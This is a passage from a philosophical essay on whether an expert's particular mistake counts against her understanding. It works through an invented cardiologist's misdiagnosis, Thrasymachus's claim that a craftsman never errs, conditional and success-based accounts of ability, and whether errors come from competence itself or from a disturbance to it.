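# Expert Competence and Particular Errors: When a Mistake Counts Against Someone's Understanding

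## The problem of the expert who gets a case wrong

Expert error is a wrong judgement or failed performance by someone who understands a subject well. Philosophers discuss it in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and in the theory of ability and skill. It also matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on a doctor or an engineer after a mistake. The difficulty is in explaining the mistake. It may show that the person understood less than others supposed, it may have come from a bad night or a faulty instrument, or it may be an occasional error that even people with a thorough understanding make. How far the person still deserves their earlier praise depends on which explanation is right.

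Suppose a cardiologist's colleagues praise her understanding of heart rhythms. Other doctors bring her the tracings they cannot read, and she can usually tell them what the rhythm is, why it looks as it does and what would change it. A man comes in with a racing heart, awake and with stable blood pressure. His electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows broad spikes. She concludes that the rhythm starts in the upper part of the heart and gives him verapamil, a drug that can stop such rhythms. But the rhythm starts in the ventricles, the lower chambers. His blood pressure collapses and he suffers lasting harm.

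This invented case is based on ordinary medicine. In what doctors call a wide complex tachycardia, the heart beats more than 100 times a minute, and the spike that marks the activation of the ventricles lasts at least 120 milliseconds. Lam and Saba (2002), in *Approach to the Evaluation and Management of Wide Complex Tachycardias*, attribute about 80 per cent of these rhythms to the ventricles (ventricular tachycardia). Others start higher up (supraventricular tachycardia) and look broad because a delay or block in the heart's conducting fibres slows the impulse. Lam and Saba cite a series in which only 32 per cent of clinicians recognised ventricular tachycardia when it presented in this form, and they warn specifically against verapamil, which can make a stable patient with ventricular tachycardia deteriorate abruptly. The case report *All That Is Wide Is Not Ventricular Tachycardia* describes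 the opposite mistake, in which doctors first treated a patient for ventricular tachycardia who turned out to have supraventricular tachycardia.

Specialists misread tracings more often than an outsider might expect. In *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, Cook, Oh and Pusic (2020) combined 78 studies and found that accuracy rose with training and specialisation but stayed well short of perfect. The summary in NEJM Journal Watch gives pooled accuracy as 42 per cent for medical students, 56 for residents, 69 for practising physicians and 75 for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. The last group includes doctors still in training, and reading a set of tracings for a study is not the same as treating a patient, so these figures do not show that a senior cardiologist fails one patient in four. Still, they suggest that the misreading was not a freak event.

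### The terms

An *error* is any wrong judgement or failed performance, whatever its cause. A writer who types "casual" for "causal" makes one, and so does a person who thinks John is in Paris when he is in Brussels. *The Ways of Error* (2009) applies the word only to agents with purposes, and holds that machines malfunction rather than err. The wide sense is more convenient here because it leaves open why a failure happened. *The Ways of Error* also distinguishes a wrong result from a wrong procedure. Someone who asks his garage mechanic for medical advice follows a wrong procedure even if the advice happens to be good. The cardiologist reached a wrong result, but the story so far doesn't include the details needed to tell whether her procedure was also wrong.

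*Expertise* is a stable, acquired ability to judge or act well across a domain, based on understanding it. A structural engineer has it if she can tell which walls carry the weight of an old house she has never entered before, and why. Eder and Brössel point out in *Experts* that no definition of the word is widely accepted, and some philosophers deny that expertise requires understanding. One of them, Thomas Grundmann, cites the mathematician Ramanujan, who reliably found theorems but couldn't prove them in the standard form of his day. Eder and Brössel reply that Ramanujan's insight looks like a model case of understanding. They also report a common assumption that matters for the cardiologist, that a person is an expert in a particular domain and at a particular time.

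Being an expert also differs from having a reputation as one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines a reputational expert as someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not he is. *Expertise Explained* (2025) likewise bases expertise on skill and knowledge and treats titles and white coats as signs of it. The colleagues' praise is another such sign, so it cannot settle whether the cardiologist has the ability they praise.

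*Understanding* is a grasp of how the facts of a domain are related, and this grasp lets someone explain, infer and handle new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. In cardiology, a student may memorise the rule that a heart rhythm is almost certainly ventricular if the ventricles beat more often than the atria, the upper chambers. A cardiologist knows that the rule holds because the atria cannot be driving ventricles that beat more often than they do. She can also work out that the sign will be missing when the impulse travels back up from the ventricles and activates the atria beat for beat, as it does in some patients.

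### Three claims and three answers

With these terms in hand, the problem takes the form of three claims.

1. The cardiologist understands heart rhythms.
2. Her misreading was an error in the domain of heart rhythms.
3. Whoever understands a domain does not err in it.

The three claims cannot all be true. If she understands heart rhythms, and anyone who understands a domain makes no errors in it, then she made no error about heart rhythms, but she did make one. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

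The expert's years of correct readings and good explanations support the claim that she understands, and Eder and Brössel count such a track record among the strongest indicators of expertise. The claim that she made an error in the domain seems to need no defence, since she misjudged a heart rhythm. The general claim, that someone who understands a domain does not make errors in it, looks too strong on its own, but it comes from the idea that understanding consists partly in the ability to handle new cases. On that view, every new tracing tests her understanding, and a wrong reading looks like a lack of it. Teachers reason this way when they tell a pupil that he would not have got the sum wrong if he had really understood it.

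One reply is that something can have a power without manifesting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that a glass may be fragile though it has not broken, and that a person may be able to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. So the fact that someone did not do something does not show that she could not. But this only partly answers the problem, because the person with her arm at her side is not trying to raise it, whereas the cardiologist was trying to read the tracing. A failure to do something when trying needs more explanation than not doing it when not trying.

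One answer to the problem is that she was no expert, because she did not understand heart rhythms after all. The extreme form of this answer is the strict view, that nobody errs while being an expert in the exact sense. Nawar (2018) discusses Thrasymachus, who defends this view in Plato's *Republic*. A milder form says only that this particular woman had a reputation for expertise without the ability. That may well be true of her, but only a look at her other readings could tell. As a general policy, however, if a single error shows a lack of understanding, hardly anyone who reads tracings for a living understands them. Even a doctor who read 99 tracings in 100 correctly, with her errors falling independently of one another, would have little more than one chance in three of reading a hundred tracings without a mistake.

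Another answer is that she does understand the domain and something else explains her error. This answer requires distinguishing errors by what explains them. A *failure of understanding* is an error explained by a mistake or gap in the agent's grasp of the domain. According to Lam and Saba, for example, many physicians believe that a patient with steady blood pressure cannot have ventricular tachycardia. This belief is false, and *Treating critical supraventricular and ventricular arrhythmias* traces errors in emergency care to much the same belief. If the cardiologist holds it, her misreading follows directly from it. A *circumstantial accident* is an error explained by something other than the agent's grasp of the domain, such as fatigue, haste, bad data or bad luck. Mistaking electrical interference on the recording for a racing heart may be an example, provided that nothing on the tracing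 would have revealed the interference to a competent reader.

Missing information is a similar problem to bad data. A past heart attack strongly suggests the ventricular rhythm, so if the referring doctor forgot to mention one, the cardiologist reasoned from an incomplete record. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* describes a study in which three cardiologists interpreted 52 electrocardiograms without any clinical information and then, three weeks later, interpreted the same ones with each patient's history. The paper cites the study as evidence that the history can affect a doctor's accuracy. The cardiologists' general grasp of heart rhythms presumably stayed much the same over those three weeks, so the history is the natural explanation for any change in their readings.

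This answer depends on the word "in" in the second claim. An error "in" the domain may be an error about its subject matter, which the misreading clearly is. It may also be an error that comes from the agent's grasp of the domain, and whether the misreading is one of these is an open question. The general claim is ambiguous in the same way. On the first reading, it means that nobody who understands heart rhythms ever misjudges one, even when exhausted or misinformed, which is hard to believe. On the second, it means only that errors do not come from a sound grasp, which is close to a truism. Some of the puzzle's force comes from switching between the two readings. But distinguishing them does not settle where the cardiologist's error came from. The answer also has a weakness. A loyal colleague could blame circumstances for every one of her errors, however many there were, and her understanding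 would then be safe only because no error could count against it.

The remaining answer is to give up the general claim and accept that someone can understand a subject and still make mistakes about it. Goldman's account of expertise allows for this. On his first definition, experts in a domain have more true beliefs and/or fewer false ones than the vast majority of people, so they can still have some false ones. He adds that they must also have a substantial body of truths and the skill to apply it to new questions. *The Trouble with Expertise*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the point about medical practice, where doctors are experts even though it is too strong to say that they know what will work in any given case.

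A doctor who knows the signs that distinguish ventricular from supraventricular tachycardia, and weighs them correctly, will still sometimes reach a false conclusion, because the signs are imperfect. In a study that Lam and Saba cite, the spikes lasted more than 140 milliseconds in 69 per cent of ventricular tachycardias and in none of the supraventricular ones. A spike that wide is therefore good evidence of a ventricular origin, but nearly a third of the ventricular cases had shorter spikes. Massaging the artery in the neck usually stops only supraventricular rhythms, but in some well-documented cases it has stopped a ventricular one.

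A defender of the general claim can reply that a doctor who knows the signs are imperfect also knows when to withhold judgement. This reply has some support in practice. Lam and Saba advise doctors to manage any wide complex tachycardia as ventricular until proven otherwise, and they recommend amiodarone, which can stop both kinds, when the origin is uncertain. The cardiologist could therefore have treated the man while leaving the diagnosis open. On this view, she can be forgiven for the misreading but not for giving verapamil. But a cardiologist who never committed herself to the supraventricular diagnosis would expose some patients to drugs they did not need. *The Ways of Error* describes a similar trade-off, in which a policy that admits no falsehoods ends up admitting no truths either. So the general claim is the hardest of the three to defend if "in the domain" refers to subject matter.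 Anyone who drops it still has to explain how much error, and what kind, is compatible with understanding, because a doctor who misread every ventricular tachycardia would not understand ventricular tachycardia.

### Expertise, cause and praise

People arguing over a case like this one tend to treat three questions as one: whether she is still an expert, what caused the error, and whether the praise stands. Answering one does not settle the others.

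Whether she is still an expert depends on her lasting ability across a whole domain, which is a separate question from what caused a single error. Suppose she does hold the false belief about stable patients, and it misled her. Her error is then a failure of understanding, but she may still read every other kind of rhythm better than anyone else in the hospital. Now suppose instead that the reader was a doctor who had left cardiology thirty years earlier and forgotten most of it, and that interference on the tracing would have misled anybody. His error is a circumstantial accident, even though he is no longer an expert.

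Praise brings in further considerations, and the harm to the patient is the one most likely to confuse matters. *The Ways of Error* distinguishes an error's extent (how far off it is) from its gravity (how serious its consequences are). In this case, an error of the same extent could have been less grave. Lam and Saba mention an uncommon type of ventricular tachycardia, found in structurally normal hearts, that responds to verapamil. If the man had had that type, the same misreading and the same drug might well have cured him by a fluke. Her grasp of heart rhythms would have been the same, but probably nobody would have asked about it. Luck of this sort seems to be common. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a review of the published evidence, found that incorrect readings seldom led to adverse outcomes for patients. The errors that get discussed are therefore likely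 to be the ones that did harm, which are not necessarily the ones that reveal most about the reader.

Whether an error is a circumstantial accident or a failure of understanding also does not settle whether the expert is to blame for it. *The Ways of Error* calls an error culpable if it comes from some flaw in the person, and inadvertent otherwise, as when someone misreads very poor handwriting. If the cardiologist made her error because she was hurrying to get home, it was a circumstantial accident, but she is still to blame. If she instead learned the false belief about stable patients from teachers she had every reason to trust, the error would be a failure of understanding, but it would be hard to hold it against her.

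## Whether an expert can err at all

On the strict view, the cardiologist was not an expert at the moment she misread the tracing. This view rests on a premise about ability that philosophers were still defending well into the twentieth century. Most people who encounter the view think it is a verbal trick, and Thrasymachus, its best-known defender, does use it to get out of a difficulty in an argument. The reasons for rejecting the premise help settle how much error expertise allows.

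### What Thrasymachus argues

In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Thrasymachus holds that justice is whatever benefits the stronger, by which he means whoever rules a city. Socrates gets him to grant that it is just to obey rulers and that rulers sometimes mistake their own advantage. If the rulers pass a law that they think will help them but that actually harms them, obeying it is both just, because it is just to obey rulers, and not just, because it does not benefit them. Cleitophon, who is listening, suggests that Thrasymachus meant whatever the rulers believe to be in their interest. Thrasymachus rejects this and instead takes back his admission that rulers err.

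Thrasymachus's reason applies to every skilled person. He asks whether we call someone a doctor because of his mistake about a patient, or a calculator because of his error in a sum. People do say that the doctor made a mistake, but Thrasymachus thinks this is loose talk. Strictly speaking, he says, no skilled person errs in so far as he is what we call him. A person errs when he loses his knowledge, and at that time he is not a craftsman. Thrasymachus counts ruling as a craft, so he concludes that a ruler, while he is a ruler, never errs about his own advantage.

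Nawar, in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic I*, finds two claims in this short speech: that an error is never an exercise of the expertise, and that whoever errs does not have the expertise at that moment.

A woman who tries to jump and trips is not exercising her ability to jump, and a surgeon who botches an operation is not exercising surgical skill in botching it. This claim about exercise seems right, but it leaves open whether the woman can still jump. She has that ability while she cooks, although cooking does not exercise it, and she may also have it while she trips. The claim about possession therefore does not follow from the claim about exercise. Thrasymachus gets to it only by adding that knowledge has left the person who errs.

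The claim about exercise is also too easy to satisfy. If only correct readings count as exercises of the ability to read tracings, then a student who gets one tracing in ten right never errs in exercising that ability either. The claim holds for the worst reader in the hospital as well as the best, so it cannot explain what is special about an expert. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, notice a similar triviality in a modern proposal, on which an ability is a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all. Anyone who raises a hand has raised it successfully. Anyone who ran 100 metres in less than five seconds would also have done so successfully, so the proposal implies that people have this ability, though nobody does.

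The claim about possession is much stronger, and it has odd results. Suppose the cardiologist reads one tracing correctly at three o'clock, misreads the next at ten past, and reads another correctly at twenty past. If the claim is true, she lost a competence that took years to acquire and regained it within twenty minutes, without forgetting or relearning anything. A defender might compare this to briefly forgetting a name, but someone who has forgotten a name cannot produce it when asked, whereas the cardiologist could presumably have explained at ten past three how a ventricular rhythm differs from a supraventricular one. The comparison fits only some errors, and the strict view is meant to cover them all.

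Socrates accepts the precise way of speaking, in which a craftsman never errs, and even says himself that no art contains any defect or error. He then asks whether a doctor in this precise sense makes money or heals the sick, and Thrasymachus answers that he heals the sick. But a healer, as a healer, seeks the patient's advantage. By the same reasoning, a ruler, as a ruler, seeks the advantage of the people he rules, which is the reverse of what Thrasymachus set out to prove. Thrasymachus responds by dropping the ideal ruler and talking about actual ones, who, he says, look after their subjects as shepherds fatten sheep.

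Shorey remarks in a note that anyone who substitutes an ideal for the concrete man must do so consistently. The remark applies to the cardiologist too. Her colleagues praised a particular woman in their hospital, and they cannot use a theory of the ideal cardiologist to decide whether to keep bringing her their tracings. Shorey also quotes Rousseau, who grants in *Émile* that the faults are the doctor's and that medicine itself is infallible, and then asks for medicine to come without the doctor.

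### Why people believed it

Commentators have mostly treated the idea of a craftsman who never errs as a desperate invention. Julia Annas, whom Nawar quotes, calls it a verbal move that contradicts what we believe about doctors and rulers. Nawar replies that some Greek medical writers already held much the same view and had a motive for holding it.

*On Places in Man*, a treatise in the Hippocratic collection, claims that medicine has been completely discovered. It says that someone who understands medicine depends very little on luck and would succeed with or without it. It adds that knowledge works whenever its owner wants to use it, while luck does not come when we wish for it. *De Arte*, another Hippocratic treatise, replies to critics who said that medicine did nothing or that its cures were lucky. It argues that nothing happens spontaneously, that luck deserves no credit for any cure,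 and that medicine heals without error.

A doctor under attack could arrive at this position by reasoning that if luck contributes nothing to a cure, the art must be enough to produce it, so a man who fails to produce a cure cannot have had the art. But a success can be due to skill even when skill alone was not enough for it. An archer can hit the target because she aimed well, even though a gust of wind would have spoiled the shot. At least one Hippocratic work, *On Ancient Medicine*, seems to recognise this. It credits the successes of medicine to reasoning rather than luck and calls the art accurate, but criticises people who think it infallible. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, went further and held that the arts are imperfect and exposed to luck. In his view, ability comes from natural aptitude and practical experience.

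The ancient treatise *De Arte* treats medicine as an unerring art and explains patients' deaths partly by redefining success. It argues that the doctor's work is to diagnose the illness correctly and give the proper orders, so a patient's failure to recover does not show that the doctor made a mistake. It adds that genuine doctors take on only diseases they can treat, and that those who encourage the treatment of hopeless cases impress no one but doctors in name only.

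The redefinition is partly sensible. If the cardiologist had recognised ventricular tachycardia and given the right drug, and the man had died anyway, his death would not have shown that she misread anything. But redefining success this way excludes only the failures that happen after the doctor has finished judging. The actual cardiologist got the diagnosis wrong and therefore gave the wrong orders, so she failed even by the standard of *De Arte*. The redefinition is also a poor answer to the critics of medicine, who asked whether doctors cure people and were told that doctors give correct instructions.

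Socrates himself says something similar at 280a of the *Euthydemus*, another of Plato's dialogues. He claims that wisdom makes people succeed in every case because it never makes a mistake, and if it did it would no longer be wisdom. Whoever has it therefore needs no good luck. Panos Dimas and Daniel Russell suggest that he has in mind a success internal to the action. On this reading, an expert striker does not always score, but she always hits the ball well. Nawar finds the suggestion attractive but asks why she should always hit it well. If we judge the kick instead of the goal, the wind and the goalkeeper no longer matter, but the striker can still mistime the kick.

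The *Hippias Minor*, a dialogue about whether it is better to err on purpose than unwillingly, has a more cautious principle. At 366b–c, Socrates says that a person is able to do something if he does it when he wishes, leaving aside anyone prevented by illness or the like. His example is writing a name. Someone who knows how to write "Socrates" can do so whenever he likes, and a fever that stops him for a day is not evidence that he lacks the ability.

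Nawar's invented archer, Diana, shows how much the exception changes. She is about to shoot in a competition when somebody knocks her arm and she drops the arrow. Thrasymachus would have to say that she lacked the ability to shoot at that moment, and he would have to say the same if a sudden fever or a quarrel in the crowd had made her drop it. By the principle in the *Hippias Minor*, she keeps her ability when her arm is knocked or a fever strikes, and perhaps also when the quarrel distracts her, depending on what Socrates means by "the like".

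### Does having an ability guarantee success?

The claim about possession does follow if we add a premise. The argument then runs:

1. If the cardiologist has the ability to read a tracing correctly at a certain time, then if she tried to read it correctly at that time, she would.
2. She tried at ten past three.
3. She did not read it correctly.
4. So she did not have the ability at ten past three.

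The argument is valid. It does not use the claim that errors are never exercises of expertise, so that claim does not support the strict view here. The argument depends entirely on the general principle behind its first step, that anyone who has an ability succeeds when they try. Nawar attributes this principle to Thrasymachus only for abilities that make up a skill.

Later philosophers defended a wider version, the conditional analysis of ability, which says that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hume and its classic modern form to G. E. Moore in 1912. Both were interested in free will. Even if it was settled in advance that a man would stay at home, it may still be true that he would have gone out if he had tried. If so, the analysis implies that he was able to go out.

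The conditional analysis combines two statements: anyone who would succeed if they tried has the ability, and anyone who has the ability would succeed if they tried. Keith Lehrer's counterexample targets the first. He imagines having such a horror of small red sweets that he cannot choose to take one, although he would take one if he chose to. The strict view needs only the second statement, and the best-known counterexample to that comes from golf.

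In his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956), J. L. Austin describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. It is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try and he missed. Yet if he is a good golfer, he presumably had the ability to hole such an easy putt.

People fail at what they are able to do in plenty of less puzzling cases. Vetter and Jaster point out that someone who can do a handstand does not lose the ability every time she gets drunk or steps onto a shaky boat, although she would fall over if she tried one then. Philosophers call an ability *masked* when it is still present but something interferes with its exercise. They took the term from discussions of properties such as fragility. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck.

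A defender of the conditional analysis could borrow the exception from the *Hippias Minor* and say that an able person would succeed if she tried and nothing prevented her. That covers the boat, the drink and Diana's arm, and perhaps undetectable interference on a tracing. But it doesn't cover the golfer, who is sober and well, putts on a flat green with nobody knocking his arm, and still pushes the ball slightly to the right.

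It is hard to say what prevented the golfer from making the putt. Perhaps a tiny movement of his wrist sent the ball off line, and a defender of the principle that an able person succeeds unless prevented could count this as prevention. But if anything that causes a failure counts as prevention, the principle means only that an able person succeeds except when something makes her fail. That is trivially true, and as true of a bad golfer as of a good one. If prevention covers only things we can identify without first looking at the result, such as illness, drink and blows to the arm, then the missed putt is still a counterexample. Kant and, more recently, Andrea Kern do explain error by something that interferes with a capacity, but it would take a separate argument to show that every error has such an explanation.

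### The ability to do it here and now

Defenders of the conditional analysis usually respond to the missed putt by distinguishing two kinds of ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific ability* to serve, because she is in a position to do it here and now. An equally well trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the *general ability*. A defender can then say that the golfer kept his general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one. The conditional analysis was meant to describe only specific abilities, so the missed putt does not refute it.

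People do talk about abilities in this way. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes a narrator who steered towards an empty lane to avoid a collision. He says everything happened so fast that he was unable to complete the manoeuvre, and he clipped the car in front. He means that he could not change lanes there, in the time he had, not that he cannot change lanes in general.

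This reply faces a difficulty, which Vetter and Jaster illustrate with a coin that slips from our fingers as we try to pick it up. Anyone who defends the conditional analysis of specific ability has to say that we were unable to pick up the coin on that occasion. Some philosophers accept this. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, cites Tony Honoré's rule for this use of "can", which says that an agent who tried and failed could not do the action, and one who tried and succeeded could. Austin's golfer would disagree. He believes that he could have holed the very putt he missed, not just that he is good at golf in general, and this is why he is angry with himself. He also faced no obvious obstacle, unlike in the car example, where there was too little time.

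Philosophers disagree about whether failure always shows the lack of a specific ability. According to Jaster, Michael Fara thinks that specific abilities can be masked, G. H. von Wright leaves room for the opposite view, and Ann Whittle thinks that all but the most specific ones can be masked. Jaster attributes the disagreement to how much of the situation each of them holds fixed. We might ask whether the golfer can hole the putt given his training and the state of the green, while letting his mood and the exact movement of his wrist vary. If we instead hold every detail fixed, and the details determine the outcome, the only situation left to consider is the actual one, in which he either holes the putt or does not.

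Thrasymachus is right in that narrowest sense. Given every fact about her and her surroundings at that moment, the cardiologist lacked the ability to read that tracing correctly. But this only repeats that she tried and failed. It doesn't explain the failure or help anyone predict the next one. Honoré's rule also has the strange consequence that a beginner who holes a long putt by a fluke was, in this sense, able to hole it, though nobody would call him a golfer for that. Expertise is lasting, so it is a general ability, and an expert can keep it while lacking the narrowest kind of specific ability on a particular occasion.

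Randolph Clarke, in an objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers a person whose general capacity is intact but who faces an obstacle that is not up to her. He says that in one ordinary sense she may well be unable to act. An exhausted cardiologist who misreads a tracing at four in the morning may be unable in this sense. She would have read it correctly after a night's sleep, but that is little comfort to the patient who needs a diagnosis then. Still, the patient's complaint is about her condition that night, and he can make it without denying that she is a cardiologist.

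### Success in enough of the cases

If ability does not guarantee success, we need another account of how the two are connected. On what Jaster calls the success view, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. A darts player, for example, can hit the bull's eye if she hits it often enough across the relevant situations in which she intends to.

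The proportion is a simple fraction:

success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends to do it and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do it)

Like the conditional analysis, the success view connects ability with what happens when a person tries to do something, but it takes more situations into account. Under the conditional analysis, only the situations closest to the actual one in which the person tries count. If she actually tries, the closest situation is the actual one, so a single failure shows that she lacks the ability. On the success view, the actual attempt is one case among many.

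Suppose the cardiologist reads 99 per cent of tracings correctly and, for simplicity, that her errors are independent. In 1,000 tracings she should expect 10 errors. Her chance of making none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of reading all 1,000 correctly, she would have to be right 99.93 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, a golfer who holes 95 per cent of his short putts has about a 36 per cent chance of holing twenty in a row, and so a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one.

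On the strict view, this golfer loses his ability and regains it about once in every twenty putts. On the success view, his ability can stay the same across the nineteen putts he holes and the one he misses, because someone with an ability of that strength misses occasionally. Likewise, the cardiologist need not have lost her knowledge when she makes a mistake, since a reader who is right 99 per cent of the time is wrong once in a hundred readings.

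Jaster distinguishes this rate from a person's track record, which covers only the attempts she has made. The two can differ through luck. A cardiologist with a true rate of 99 per cent would usually make between 4 and 16 errors in 1,000 tracings, so one cardiologist may have four times as many recorded errors as another who is equally good. The record is evidence of the ability, and often the only evidence we have. But a person can have the ability before she has any record, and a short run of good or bad results may be misleading.

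Jaster also gives more weight to better performances, because counting successes is not always enough. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time they try, although one plays it beautifully and the other plays it badly. How much quality matters compared with reliability depends, on her view, on the context. We may care about a person's best performance or about the average. When we judge an emergency doctor's ability to prevent damage, she suggests, we may care most about the worst outcomes, so that the better doctor is the one with fewer deaths, even if the other has more complete recoveries.

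Counting deaths would be a poor way to measure how well the cardiologist reads tracings, because the harm a misreading does depends partly on luck. If we want to weight her readings by quality, we should ask how far each was from the truth and how good her reasons were.

### Which situations are relevant

The success view depends heavily on which situations count as "relevant", and a critic may suspect that it depends on this too heavily. Jaster considers Fred, in effect a trained gymnast, who has done many handstands but now has a broken arm. If we count every situation in which Fred has his actual balance and muscles, whether or not his arm is broken, he succeeds in most of them, so he can do a handstand. If we count only situations in which his arm is broken, he succeeds in hardly any, so he cannot. Jaster accepts both answers, because the first describes Fred's general ability and the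 second a more specific one. The context of the question determines which ability is at issue.

The choice arises even among general abilities. Kittle imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. Even when no music is playing, we can truly say that each of them is able to memorise a pack, so all four abilities are general, but we assess them under different conditions. Similarly, when Kittle says that he can play tennis, he means on a proper court in good weather, so his claim can be true even though he might be unable to play in a sandstorm.

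An expert may resemble Marvin more than her colleagues realise. Suppose the cardiologist reads almost perfectly in a quiet office, with the patient's history and an old tracing beside her, and much worse in a crowded emergency department at night. Her success rate depends on which setting we count. The mix of cases matters just as much. Suppose 20 of her 1,000 tracings show a wide complex tachycardia, and she reads the other 980 correctly but gets only 10 of the 20 right. She is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but no better than chance on the hardest tracings, where a choice between two diagnoses matters most.

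A high success rate can even come from no skill at all. Since about 80 per cent of wide complex tachycardias are ventricular, a doctor who gave that diagnosis every time, without looking, would be right in about four cases out of five. The success view can deny that this doctor is competent if the relevant situations include enough supraventricular rhythms, because he would get every one of them wrong. A doctor who can tell the two apart would do well with either. But the view gives this result only after someone has decided that the mix of cases should vary.

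So the question whether the cardiologist can read tracings has no answer until we know which tracings and under what conditions. I would not count this against the success view by itself, because we also need to know the conditions when we say that someone can swim, such as whether we mean in a pool or across a cold, fast river. But choosing the conditions after seeing the errors would be objectionable, because the cardiologist's friend could then dismiss every situation in which she failed as irrelevant, and an enemy could count only those situations.

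A fairly simple protection against this is to judge the cardiologist by the situations in which she earned her reputation or in which people now rely on her. She earned her reputation on tracings that other doctors had failed to interpret, so difficult tracings are relevant, and her admirers cannot set them aside when she gets one wrong. If the hospital is deciding whether to put her on the night shift, the relevant situations are those that come up at night. She may be an expert for one purpose but not for the other.

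### How a skilled person can fail most of the time

The success view may seem stronger than it is when the examples are golfers and cardiologists, because both succeed far more often than they fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ability to hit a Major League fastball as an example of a rare and notable ability. A professional baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten official attempts is having an excellent season. If his chance is 30 per cent each time, he will get no hits in about a quarter of the games in which he has four attempts. Most of his attempts end in error, in the wide sense of the word, yet he is plainly an expert.

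Vetter and Jaster discuss a more extreme case: they say Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. They also report Anthony Kenny's suggestion that one performance may be enough to establish some abilities, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. These cases are awkward for accounts that require a high success rate without exception. Vetter and Jaster quote Ernest Sosa, for whom a competence ensures success in suitably normal conditions or makes it highly likely, and John Greco, for whom an ability requires a high rate of success in a given environment. If "high" means more often than not, the hitter meets neither requirement.

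The success view avoids this result because it requires only a *sufficiently* high proportion of successes, and Jaster says that what is sufficient varies with the context. Three hits in ten may be enough in baseball, while three correct readings in ten would be far too few in cardiology. A critic can fairly object that the threshold is then adjusted to give the verdict we already wanted. If so, the view allows the hitter to be an expert but does not explain why he is one, because the threshold has to come from outside the view.

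Part of the explanation is the difficulty of the task. A major-league hitter faces pitchers who have trained for years to make him miss, and fielders who may catch the ball even when he hits it well. He would succeed far more often against a school pitcher, and an ordinary adult would have almost no chance against major-league pitchers. Three in ten is therefore a high success rate compared with what other people can do. We cannot judge whether a percentage is good without knowing how hard the task is.

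But being better than other people is not enough either. Someone might predict earthquakes a little more successfully than everyone else and still be wrong so often that nobody should act on the predictions. Goldman's account of expertise likewise requires more than doing better than most people. We have another reason to set the threshold high for the cardiologist. She can often ask a colleague or withhold judgement, so we can expect more of the readings she does commit to. A hitter, by contrast, has to deal with each pitch as it comes, and his team can lose an out without much harm.

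Even a well-chosen threshold leaves out why an expert makes her errors, which her colleagues would want to know. Suppose two cardiologists each make 10 errors in the same 1,000 ECG tracings. The first makes hers at the end of long shifts, on tracings of every sort. The second makes all of hers because she believes that a patient with steady blood pressure cannot have ventricular tachycardia. By success rate, the two are equally able. Yet the hospital could help the first by changing her hours, while it would have to tell the second that she is wrong about stable patients.

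## Whether the error comes from the expertise or from something that disturbs it

The hospital can explain one cardiologist's errors by her long shifts and the other's by her false belief. Suppose a third cardiologist also makes 10 errors in the same 1,000 tracings, although she was always rested and has no false beliefs about heart rhythms. Philosophers disagree about how to explain errors like hers. On one view, call it the *disturbance view*, competence never produces an error by itself, so something must have interfered with it, even if nobody can find out what. On the *common-source view*, the same abilities produced both her correct and her incorrect readings.

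The explanation affects what the hospital should do. If something disturbed her, the hospital can try to remove it and leave her skill as it is. If her errors and successes have a common source, the hospital may be unable to get rid of some errors without losing correct readings too.

### The argument for a disturbance

The disturbance view rests on an argument about what capacities are:

1. What counts as success defines a capacity. The capacity to read tracings, for example, is a capacity to read them correctly.
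2. An error is not a success.
3. A capacity explains only what it is a capacity to do.
4. So the capacity does not explain the error.
5. Every error has an explanation.
6. So something outside the capacity explains the error.

Unlike Thrasymachus, someone who accepts this argument can say that the cardiologist was still competent when she misread the tracing, but that her competence did not cause the misreading. A cause outside the capacity may still be within the person, since one part of her mind might disturb another.

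The weak point is the premise that a capacity explains only what it is a capacity to do. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to detect a small fire will also go off when someone burns the toast. Its sensitivity explains both the true alarm and the false one, even though we define its purpose as detecting fires. If human competence is like this, we can define it by success and still use it to explain failure.

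Douglas Lavin, whose argument Fix discusses, raises a related puzzle about error in action. If the capacity to act consists partly in following certain principles, so that anyone who acts is following them, it is hard to see how an action could violate them.

### Descartes and Kant

René Descartes had a theological reason to look for the cause of error outside our faculties. In the Fourth Meditation (1641), he asks how he can make mistakes if God, who is not a deceiver, gave him his faculty of judgement. He answers that judging takes two faculties, the intellect and the will. The intellect only presents ideas, so he finds no error in it, strictly speaking. The will accepts or rejects those ideas, and he finds no defect in it because it is as free as a will could be. But the will reaches further than the intellect, so people can assent to things they do not clearly understand.

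Descartes concludes that he will avoid error if he withholds judgement whenever he lacks a clear and distinct perception. If he judges anyway and is right, he is still at fault, because he was right by chance. The fault lies in how he uses his faculties, so God is not to blame. Descartes admits that God could have impressed on him never to judge without a clear perception, but suggests that the universe as a whole may be more perfect if some of its parts can err. The cardiologist's teachers could similarly say that they trained her well and she misused her training. But if a patient asked why they had not also trained her to pause, they could hardly reply that the world may be better if some doctors can err.

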